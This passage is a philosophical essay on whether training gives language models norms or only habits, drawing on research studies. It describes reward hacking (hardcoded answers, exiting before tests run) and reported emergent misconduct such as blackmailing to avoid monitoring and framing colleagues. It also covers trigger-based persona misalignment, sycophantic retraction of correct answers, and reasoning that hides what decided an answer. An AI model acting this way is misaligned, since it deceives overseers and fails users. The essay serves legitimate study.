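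The main objection to Ginsborg's account is that taking an answer to be appropriate is already a thought with content. The sceptic doubts that anything fixes the content of thoughts, so he can ask what makes this one about appropriateness. Ginsborg replies that "appropriate" is a special case, because people don't seem to grasp it by extending past uses of a word, as they do with "plus" and "green". She admits that her account explains meaning only in part, since it takes this one normative attitude for granted. The admission is fair, but it puts her closer to the built-in view than the label "middle position" suggests, because something in the child must be normative from the start, and training doesn't explain it.

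She also considers a child who says "43" with equal conviction. She answers the charge that siding with the first girl is arbitrary by saying that we simply see that 42 fits and 43 doesn't, and that this intuition outweighs the thought that the two children are on a par. She takes the same line with a prodigy who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128. The prodigy is following a rule, since those numbers are the nearest neighbours of certain primes, but owes us an explanation that a child who says "10" does not. This describes our reactions accurately, but the argument depends heavily on what "we" see, and a follower of Wittgenstein would say that our agreement in such reactions is what gives "fits" its use.

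*Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) argues that Ginsborg's solution fails for several reasons, including that she wrongly denies that understanding a word guides a speaker in using it. Her idea is also hard to test. The puppet studies don't test it, because on her account a girl who finds "42" fitting need not think that another child who says "43" has made a mistake. A better test would be to watch how a child responds to her own slips when no adult is there to approve. Even then, Ginsborg admits she can't definitively rule out that the girl's sense of fit is only a mixture of feelings, such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval. If so, the girl differs from the parrot only in how refined her feelings are.

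## Whether training gives a machine norms or only habits

When a child calls a red ball green and her father shakes his head, he makes her less likely to say it again. On Sellars's account, he also helps make her subject to a rule for using the word. Developers' feedback clearly changes what a language model is likely to say, but philosophers disagree about whether it also makes the model subject to rules or only gives it new habits.

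### What a judge's choice does to a model

Suppose a model has to describe a photograph of a white card under a red lamp, and it produces two answers. Answer A is "The card only looks red", and answer B is "The card is red". A judge prefers A. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict such choices by giving each answer a score. Arai and Tsugawa write the penalty that guides its training as:

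$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the request, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer the judge preferred, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the other answer, and *r<sub>θ</sub>* is the score from a reward model with parameters *θ*. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over all comparisons. The function σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>) turns a difference in scores, *d*, into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the estimated probability that a judge will pick *y<sub>w</sub>*.

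If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Then σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the penalty is about 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the penalty would be about 1.17, so training would change the parameters more.

The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.37. It also leaves out why the judge preferred A, which might be because A is true or because it sounds more cautious. If another judge thought the card was red and chose B, the two answers would swap places in the formula and training would push the scores the other way.

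If seven judges in ten prefer A, the formula's average penalty is lowest when σ is exactly 0.7, which requires a score difference of about 0.85. The best possible reward model therefore predicts how judges divide. But if only seven accountants in ten say that 68 plus 57 is 125, that answer is still completely correct.

Developers then use these scores to adjust the chatbot itself. They maximise:

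$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y|x)\,|\,\pi^{\mathrm{IT}}(y|x)\big)\right]$$

The KL term measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage, and *β* sets how large the penalty is for that movement. Suppose the chatbot could only give A or B and initially gave them equally often. With the scores above and *β* at 0.5, the ideal result is a chatbot that gives A about 83% of the time. With *β* at 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, and only *β*, which the developers choose, is different.

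These formulas describe what a model tends to do and how training changes it. They contain no "ought", but neither would a complete description of what a frown does to Nell's brain. If correction binds Nell to a standard, it does so because of something missing from that description, and the same might be true of a model.

### Statistical and inferential norms

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues that models lack what Nell acquires. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, explains and extends its argument. On this account, models master *statistical norms*, about which words typically follow others, while people master *inferential norms*, about what follows from a claim and what it rules out. A model might therefore print "so it isn't green" after "It's red" because people often write such things, without grasping that one colour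 excludes the other.

According to Sambrotta, the article accepts that preference training involves a kind of correction but holds that the result is still conformity to a pattern. Brandom criticised regularism for treating such conformity as following a norm. Sambrotta adds that a model responds to a different kind of norm, so it isn't like a beginner with a partial grasp of inference.

The description fits next-word prediction fairly well but preference training badly. Both answers about the card are ordinary English, and a judge may prefer the less common one. The word "statistical" also describes only how a model learned. If a model goes from "red all over" to "not green" even for objects nobody has written about, it has learned a pattern of valid inference, even if it learned that pattern statistically.

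Sambrotta has a better argument, which doesn't depend on statistics. Treating someone's remark as wrong, in the relevant sense, means taking her to be committed to it and answerable for it. If nobody treats a model as committed and answerable in this way when training it, its training lacks something that a child's has.

*Asymmetric Communication* goes further, holding that training signals only cause changes in a model, whereas making a commitment requires a position among people who can challenge and sanction one another. It says that no evidence about a system's behaviour could show that the system has this position, but leaves open whether future institutions might give systems one. Marchettoni (2025) argues instead that an AI system counts as a participant if it can exchange reasons with others. Experiments on training matter much more on Marchettoni's view, but they should have some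 relevance on the other view too, since adults stop treating Nell as a beginner because of what she has learned to do.

Arai and Tsugawa argue that preference training itself has a normative dimension, because it uses people's assessments to shape what a model produces. They combine this with a consensus theory of truth for language models. The case of the forgetful clerks shows the problem with this combination. If the clerks were the judges, they would prefer 115 to 125, and on a consensus theory the model's 115 would then be true. Arai and Tsugawa base their account on Brandom, but he insists that a whole community can agree and still be wrong. Arai and Tsugawa have explained how a community can influence a model, but not yet how the model could be correct or incorrect.

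A system might have more than a habit without being bound by a norm. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses rules built into a system's architecture, which move it from one thought to another because of the thoughts' logical form, whatever they are about. A system can behave as such a rule requires without having it, or have it and often fail to behave that way. But a built-in rule can be a bad one. Someone who reasons "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is using a rule, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since a burst pipe would also wet the street. Finding a rule inside a model would therefore show that the model had more than a habit, but something other than the rule's presence would have to make it right or wrong.

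### Correcting Nell and correcting a model

The two kinds of correction differ in several ways, and some of the differences matter much more than others.

| | Nell | A model in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| What the corrector responds to | One remark about something they can both see | Two answers to the same request |
| What reaches the learner | A frown, and later a reason | A change to its parameters, usually without the judge's reason |
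| Whether the learner can answer back | Yes, once she can talk well enough | No |
| Whether the corrector follows the same rule | Yes, and Nell may catch him breaking it | Not necessarily, since judges often apply developers' instructions |
| When correction ends | Never completely | When developers stop training |
| Whether the learner corrects others | Yes, when her brother calls a ball red and green all over | Sometimes, since developers use some models as judges |

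The lack of a reason matters less than it seems to. Nell's first corrections don't come with reasons she can understand either, but Sellars thought they could still work. Developers could also ask judges to explain their choices and train a model on the explanations.

Sambrotta's requirement about commitment also separates Nell from the model less clearly than it seems to. When Nell is just starting to talk, her father treats her noises as claims, though they aren't yet claims. If treating them this way is enough to make his frowns part of a practice, then what distinguishes her from the model at the beginning is mostly what he expects of her.

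The model that judges other models is somewhat like Nell when she corrects her brother. But Nell applies the same rule to her own speech, while a model may not meet the standards it applies to another model's answers.

The most important difference is that Nell can answer back. When her father tells her that a striped ball isn't red, she can point to a red stripe, and he may take back what he said. In preference training, the model can't challenge the judge's choice. Brandom could reasonably call this management rather than a practice of giving reasons. But developers arranged the training this way, and they could arrange it differently.

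### Passing the test without doing the sum

Suppose developers ask a model to write a program that adds two numbers. They test the program by checking that it gives 4 for 2 and 2, and 110 for 55 and 55. A program that stores those two answers and gives 5 for everything else will pass, even though it computes something very like quus instead of addition.

Programmers call this trick *hardcoding*. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a reward without doing the task the reward was for. Kripke's sceptic made up quus to raise a philosophical problem, and nobody has been found to mean quus by "plus". Reward hacking is a practical counterpart, because models do learn deviant rules of this kind.

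As long as the tests are good enough, the rules "solve the problem" and "pass the tests" lead to the same rewards, so the rewards don't show which rule a model has learned. The difference becomes visible when a model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, which developers can discover by reading its program.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) separated the two rules by changing the tests for 103 programming problems to require incorrect results. A program that did what the problem asked would fail. A model could still pass by hardcoding the expected results or by making its program exit before any test ran, and the instructions hinted at both tricks.

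Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose one attempt in four passes by exiting early. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. The successful attempt scores above the average, so training makes attempts like it more likely. Once all four pass by exiting early, none scores above the average and the model stops changing. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it ended up hacking almost every time.

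The altered tests favoured the wrong rule, which goes beyond underdetermination. Yet the reward was 1 whether a program passed by a trick or in some other way. To call the trick a hack, we have to look at what the problem asked for.

### Permission to cheat

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that learning to hack can change a model's behavior well beyond programming. According to Jose and Stastny's description of the study, models that learned to hack in training went on to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research, though nobody had rewarded them for any of this. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

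*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Anthropic researchers, using real coding environments from the company's own training, found three remedies that worked. These were preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training with human feedback, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the researchers told the model during training that the hack was acceptable. With this method, the model still learned to hack, but it no longer went on to misbehave in other ways.

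Jose and Stastny found the same effect. One of their instructions was, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." They then tested the trained models in situations including one where a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. In another, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. Compared with models that had never learned to hack, those that had learned without permission scored higher for misconduct, and those that had learned with permission scored about the same.

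This looks a little like the experiments with the puppet Max, whose move counted as a mistake only if he had said he would dax. If training had only strengthened a habit of exiting early, it would be hard to explain why permission to do so affects whether a model later frames a colleague.

The effect is not yet well established, though. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK's AI Security Institute with other openly available models. The models learned to hack consistently, but only some of them misbehaved more widely. Giving them permission to hack had no measurable benefit, and the models told to "please hack" had the highest average rate of misconduct, although the margins of error were wide. Even in Jose and Stastny's experiment, hacking without permission raised the average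 misconduct score only from 0.265 to 0.298 once they left out the blackmail scenario, which critics consider unrealistic.

### A violation or only words in the prompt

Where permission does help, one possible explanation is that the model treats the hack as a violation unless it has permission. The model first learned from text written by people, in which those who cheat at one thing are often dishonest about others. Training it to cheat could therefore make it more like a cheat in general, while training it on a permitted hack may not have this effect.

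The other explanation is that the permission works as a label. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation prompting as moving the triggers for bad behaviour out of ordinary contexts. On this explanation, the model has learned to behave badly when certain words are present, and the words have this effect because they are unusual, not because they give permission.

One way to separate the explanations is to change the words after training. If the behaviour depends on the meaning of the permission, an instruction that forbids the behaviour shouldn't bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained it on answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the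 trained models for their names in the same unusual format as the training questions.

When tested without the instruction they were trained with, seven of the ten models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without it. When the researchers put the instruction back, nearly all the answers were "Hitler". The prompts "Never adopt any unexpected characters" and "When roleplaying, be funny!" also led models to claim to be Hitler in a substantial share of answers. The results varied widely between models, and with a different training instruction only very similar wording had this effect. Still, the prohibition worked like a label, since it triggered the behavior it prohibited.

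These models learned from ready-made examples, though, while the models in Anthropic's study learned from their own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore ran another experiment closer to reinforcement learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction. Afterwards, an instruction to give *right* answers to trivia caused no misconduct, as we would expect if the meaning of the words mattered.

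With the original instruction in place, about 12% of the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, were still misaligned. When the model had learned from another model's answers, the figure was about 22%. Yet the instruction permitted wrong answers only to trivia, and it required the model to handle everything else "truthfully and helpfully". Someone allowed to bluff at poker knows that this doesn't allow her to lie to her doctor. The model had partly learned to treat the permission as a sign that bad behaviour would follow.

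In the newest study, from September 2026, Jose and Stastny asked whether a model could already believe that reward hacking was permitted. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents, including an imitation magazine article from 2035, that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, defended it when challenged and approved of its own hacks. By these measures, it believed that hacking was acceptable.

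The belief taught by the documents didn't protect the models. After learning to hack, models trained on the documents had misconduct scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without them. Part of the gap came from the blackmail scenario, where the documents had raised the score before any hacking began. Without that scenario, learning to hack still raised the average score of the document-trained models by 0.134, compared with 0.033 for the others. Permission in the prompt still generally helped the document-trained models, though one version was unreliable.

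In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents that said AI systems that hack judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, the model appealed to consequences more often, which didn't happen without the documents. They conclude that the documents could create a new association but couldn't break the old one between hacking and bad conduct. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and used very little text compared with a model's original training, so a larger effort might break it.

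The failure bears on inferential norms. The model printed that hacking is acceptable, but if that claim had guided it, learning to hack shouldn't have led it to do worse things. People can show the same mismatch. Someone whose parents taught her that card games are sinful may change her mind and still feel wicked when she picks up a hand of cards. But with people we can usually tell that the feeling conflicts with a belief, because the belief guides much of what they do.

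On balance, these experiments favour an explanation in terms of associations. Models seem to have absorbed a connection between cheating and other wrongdoing from people who regard cheating as a violation, and a few words in the prompt can block that connection. This is richer than a habit of exiting early, but it doesn't require a model to recognise a violation. A better test would keep the wording of the permission the same and vary whether it comes from a developer, who can permit a hack, or from a stranger who leaves a comment in one of the files and has no such authority. A model sensitive to violations should respond to this difference, at least once it had learned who was in charge.

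### Rewards without a judge

The claim that models learn only statistical norms is hardest to defend for training on checkable rewards, where no person looks at each answer. A program that checks sums rewards 125 because it is the sum of 68 and 57, and would do so no matter how many people mistakenly wrote 115. Its rewards therefore depend on what is correct rather than on what people accept, a distinction that Brandom thinks any norm of thought requires.

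Sellars could argue that the social-practice view allows for this, even though nobody is there to hold the model to anything, because the developers are still the trainers. They accept a rule about how answers ought to be, and they write a program to bring such answers about. Similarly, Nell's parents would still have been teaching her if they had used a toy that lit up whenever she named a colour correctly.

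By Brandom's standard, replacing the human judge with a program makes little difference, because a judge who clicks on the better answer doesn't give a model any commitments either. A reward is like the beating outside the hut, which changes what people are likely to do without changing what they are permitted to do. So checkable rewards don't refute the social-practice view, and they make it clearer that feedback from people isn't enough for a social practice.

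Jose and Stastny's altered tests show why the program can't be the final standard. The tests rejected correct solutions, and nothing in the program or the rewards marked this as an error. On the theory that training gives internal states their functions, the states behind the hacks were performing their function, because training selected them for passing these tests. Appealing to the researchers' purposes doesn't help either, because they wanted the model to hack.

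Even so, a program that exits early does not correctly solve the problem. The meaning of the words in the problem did not depend on the goals of the model or the researchers. A defender of the social-practice view can say that this is how shared norms work. A follower of Dretske can accept that the answer was incorrect and still ask why anyone in the experiment ought to have given a better one.

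## Whether language models keep track of what they have said and can answer for it

A program can pass an addition test by storing the expected answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations the same way, by looking up stored replies. If such a machine is possible, a system could talk exactly like someone who understands and yet understand nothing. We would then have to find out how a system produces its replies to judge whether it understands.

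### Block's lookup machine

Block's machine holds hour-long typed conversations. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length and keep the ones in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine never gives a foolish reply, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on what the behaviour is.

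Nobody could build this machine. If the judge chose from only 1,000 possible remarks and made 30 of them, the list would need 10<sup>90</sup> branches, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block's argument still works against anyone who defines intelligence as a kind of behaviour, because it only requires the machine to be possible in principle. But a language model is far too small to hold such a list, so if it talks sensibly for an hour, it must be working out most of its replies in some other way. Its behaviour is therefore good evidence against pure lookup, though it doesn't show what the model does instead.

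A speaker who understands can usually stick to what she has settled on, work out what her claims imply, and give the reason that actually led her to an answer. A mimic might lack any of these abilities. Researchers have tested language models for all three, sometimes by looking inside the model.

### Thinking of an object

In a game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot in the first role makes up each answer to fit the ones before, without choosing an object at the start. Their evidence was that regenerating a reply, which many chatbots allow, can change the object. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot might name a lighthouse, then name a windmill when the reply is regenerated, and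 both fit the earlier answers equally well. The paper gave no figures for how often this happens.

People can play this way too. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares the chatbot's play with a party game that the American physicist John Wheeler described. Wheeler's friends secretly agreed not to choose an object, and each only had to give an answer consistent with the earlier ones. Block's machine could also play perfectly without thinking of anything. So consistent answers in a single game can't show that a player has an object in mind. Researchers have to run the same game in several ways and compare the results.

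Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, did this with numbers. They told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, supplied a reply in which it claimed to have done so, and then asked about one number, such as "Is it 3?" They asked about each number 200 times, always in a fresh conversation. If the model picks a number *x* before it hears the question and then answers honestly, the chances of a "yes" must add up to 1:

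$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x = i) = 1$$

The model doesn't have to pick each number equally often. If it chose 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the rest, the sum would still be 1 (0.6 + 0.4). But for 11 of the 17 models the sum was below 0.05, because they answered "no" almost every time, whichever of the ten numbers the researchers asked about.

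Two models had sums close to 1, but a sum of 1 doesn't prove that a model has picked a number. One of them, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, had a sum of 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from. Its sum rose to 2.18 with three numbers and fell to almost zero with forty, so it probably came close to 1 with ten by luck.

A model's internal state at any point depends only on its parameters and the text so far. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses this fact to rule out a hidden choice in some cases. Suppose a model is asked to pick a secret number and replies only "DONE", and the whole conversation before it reveals the number is identical in a hundred runs. The model's state just before the reveal is then the same in every run. If it reveals 7 in some runs and 4 in others, the difference arose while it was generating its last reply, so it can't have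 picked different numbers beforehand.

Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for cases where researchers mistake a choice that a model makes in its answer for one it had made earlier. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), the model plays twenty questions, and a special phrase can interrupt the game and require the model to give the number of its secret word on a list. Shkolnikov objects that in tests of this kind the interruption becomes part of the text, so the reply shows what the model favours after the interruption, not what it had in mind before.

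### Keeping notes

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and in a game of Hangman they could pick the secret word there. But chat systems have usually deleted this reasoning after each reply. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a model without its earlier reasoning can't play the game properly. Suppose the player has uncovered "\_ a \_ e" and guesses K. The model must fill in the letter if the secret word is "lake", and say that K isn't in the word if it is "game". The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a model with nothing else to go on is equally likely to fill in the K in either.

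The proof also assumes that the secret can differ between games in which the conversation has been the same. A model that always chose "game" as its secret word would answer correctly without revealing it. The argument therefore rules out only the ordinary human kind of hidden choice, where someone could just as well have picked a different word without anyone else noticing.

Baldelli and colleagues then tested four openly available models in 50 games per model and setting. After four turns they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was one particular word, either the one the model had given or one of four others that also fitted. A model passed if it said yes only to its own word. In a second task the model played a patient with a hidden illness, so that a medical student could practise diagnosis.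 The table gives the percentage of games each model passed, first with only the visible conversation and then with its earlier reasoning kept.

| Model | Hangman, conversation only | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, conversation only | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
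| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Without their reasoning, some models said yes to several words and others said no to every word, including their own. A private note, usually under 100 tokens (short pieces of text), also helped, and the largest Qwen model passed every game of Hangman with one. Baldelli and colleagues also recorded failures at Hangman in the ordinary chat versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from late 2025. A short note removes most of the problem, so it comes from how developers had set up these chat systems and is not a lasting limit of language models.

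Huang and colleagues regard written reasoning as a workaround, like using a calculator. They asked models to perform a mathematical magic trick that starts with four secret numbers and always ends with two matching ones. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, succeeded in all 150 attempts, although its sum in the number game was only 0.64. The trick doesn't require an early choice, because a model can make up the numbers at the end and then work through all the steps. But if a model writes a word down and later uses it to answer, it's hard to see why the note should count for less than a memory, since people use diaries to help them keep promises.

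Neither team tested people. Most adults can surely remember one word for four turns, but many would fail the magic trick without taking notes.

The views differ on how much these failures matter. Brandom would treat "I've thought of a number" as a claim, and a model that makes it without having settled on a number isn't entitled to it. One such claim doesn't show that the model misunderstands the word "number". Losing the secret matters more for a follower of Dretske, because an intention has to last long enough to guide what someone does later. A model could form the same plan again from the same conversation, but it couldn't keep a plan that the conversation doesn't determine. Defenders of the built-in view can treat the failure as bad memory, since a person with amnesia may understand every question in the game.

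### Defining a rhyme scheme

A model can keep track of ordinary claims more easily than secrets, because the claims stay in the conversation. Following them to their consequences is harder. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then fills a gap in such a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When the researchers ask whether the word rhymes, it correctly answers no.

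Mancoridis and colleagues think this combination reveals a general problem with giving models exams written for people. No exam can rule out every wrong rule that fits the answers, as the case of quus shows. Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. A good exam is a small set of questions *S* such that:

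$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

Nobody who passes an arithmetic exam means quus by "plus", so passing is good evidence that a pupil can add. But a model may misunderstand a concept in ways that lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, so it could pass the exam and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. A follower of Wittgenstein would expect this, because exams rely on people finding it natural to continue a rule in the same way, and models may not continue it that way.

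The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise, produce and edit examples. The models made mistakes in recognising examples about 27% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means pure guessing. They failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% of the time at editing them.

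No people took the same test, and the researchers judged for themselves that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. That is plausible for rhymes but less so for biases, where the models had to match experts' opinions about posts from an online forum. People can also state a rule and break it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by likelihood. Among doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, 85% ranked "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller", though they surely knew that two things can't be more likely together than one of them alone.

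Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or non-example of a concept and then to classify what they had produced. GPT-4o's classification conflicted with its original answer about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. But GPT-4o did better than o3-mini when models graded their own answers to questions they had written, so at least one of the two tests must measure something besides a grasp of concepts. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and o3-mini's low rate on the first test is a good reason not to treat self-contradiction as a permanent feature of language models.

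A model that really could define "rhyme" but not recognise rhymes would fail Sellars's and Brandom's test of understanding, which is mastery of a word's use. Frost could be more forgiving, because he expects that something with a capacity to know will sometimes exercise it imperfectly. But he would need a single capacity that explains both the good definition and the bad rhyme, and the two might come from separate habits. The errors matter least to theories on which a state gets its content from its function, since an internal state can represent rhyme even if the model often fails to use that state.

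### Heavier than an elephant, lighter than a cat

A language model can also answer many questions before it contradicts itself. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object, then asked it up to 250 questions about the object's size, weight, density and hardness. If it says the object is heavier than an elephant, it is committed to denying that the object is lighter than a cat. On average, GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions, and it finished 13.5% of the 200 games without a contradiction.

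The researchers conclude that the model failed because it had no object in mind, but their own control experiments suggest another cause. When they named the object in every question, the success rate rose only to 21%, and when they also supplied the correct order of all the objects, it rose to 27.5%. A model given both the object and the correct order should never contradict itself, so most of its failures must come from mistakes in comparing things. The researchers didn't ask people to answer 250 such questions. Few people would do so without a mistake, though they probably wouldn't make one when comparing an elephant with a cat.

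Some contradictions are due to chance. A chat system usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 will print "no" about once in ten tries. Shkolnikov points out that such a false answer doesn't show that the model favoured it. The answer is more like a slip of the tongue than a change of mind, and researchers can tell which it is only by looking at the probabilities.

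### "Are you sure?"

If Ann says a coin is copper and Ben asks whether she is sure, he has given her no reason to think it isn't. She should check her grounds and keep her claim if they are good. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten language models in this way after they answered a question. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. In the same year Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer.

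These are old models, and changing an answer when challenged isn't always wrong. In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models corrected a wrong answer in about 44% of cases and made the mistake of giving up a right answer for a wrong one in about 15%.

People also give way. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched another, after a group of actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time, though people who answered alone almost never made a mistake. Many who agreed said afterwards that they had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. But Asch's participants faced a group, while the models gave way to one person who had offered no evidence.

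*Not One Belief* (2026) tests whether a model that gives way to a user still keeps the right answer internally. It uses a *probe*, a small program trained to read from a model's internal state whether its answer is true. The researchers trained the probe on the model's first answer, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the probe's reading moved with the model's final answer. So this model seems unlike those of Asch's participants who privately disagreed with what they said. But Orgad and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that a model can encode the correct answer while printing a wrong one.

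On the social-practice view, dropping a correct answer for no reason is the most damaging failure. A speaker who withdraws whatever anyone questions isn't keeping track of what she is entitled to say, so her claims and retractions are both empty. On the intention-based view, if preference training has given a model the purpose of pleasing the user, giving way may serve that purpose even though it fails the user, who wanted the truth.

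### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model with parts that are easier to interpret, traced which parts led to the answer, and checked the result by changing those parts in the original. They found that the model uses two routes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is in the nineties, and the other calculates that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines these results to get 95.

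When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens. It had actually used a different method. It probably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and learned separately to do them by finding whatever method predicted the right number.

Block's machine would store 95 next to "36 + 59". Claude looks up only the last digit of the answer from the last digits of the two numbers, and it can use that digit for many sums. Children who know by heart that 6 plus 9 is 15 do much the same. Looking inside the model therefore shows that it has some general way of adding, even though its report of that method is false.

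The seriousness of the false report depends on whether the model's stated reason is meant to justify the answer or to explain how the model reached it. Carrying the one justifies 95 very well, since anyone who doubts the answer can check it that way. Brandom is concerned with whether a speaker can show that she is entitled to a claim, and the model can. An experienced clerk who sees the total at a glance and then proves it on paper has done nothing wrong. But the researchers had asked how the model reached its answer, and carrying the one was an incorrect answer to that question.

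People also describe their own thinking badly. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

### Hints that a model doesn't mention

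A model's false account of how it did a sum does little harm if the sum is right, but a stated reason that hides what decided an answer does more. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for a new question too, and their plausible explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in 2025 with models that write out their reasoning at length before answering. They gave each model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer to A, they checked whether the model acknowledged using the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did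 worse, but they had no way to notice the effect of position, whereas the models could have cited the hint in the text.

A model's written reasoning can, however, affect what it does. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) finds this in 250 games in which a model repeatedly decides whether to cooperate with an opponent. The researchers removed sentences from the model's reasoning to see how its choice would change. They also found that the model usually formed a belief about its opponent before it settled on a move. It sometimes abandoned a correct belief later, and its confidence grew over time whether the belief was right or wrong. So even reasoning that helps produce an answer can leave out something that mattered.

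Brandom's view suggests a different test from the one Chen and colleagues used. If a speaker gives a reason for a claim and someone refutes that reason, she should give up the claim or find another reason. A researcher could refute the model's stated reason, leave the hint in place and see whether the answer changes. If the model still chose A and gave a new argument after each refutation, its reasons wouldn't support its claim. People also rationalise in this way when they have made up their minds in advance.

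### A planted thought

To report its real reasons, a model would need some access to its own internal states. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested for such access in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's internal state in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable conditions. It almost never reported an added thought when no pattern had been added.

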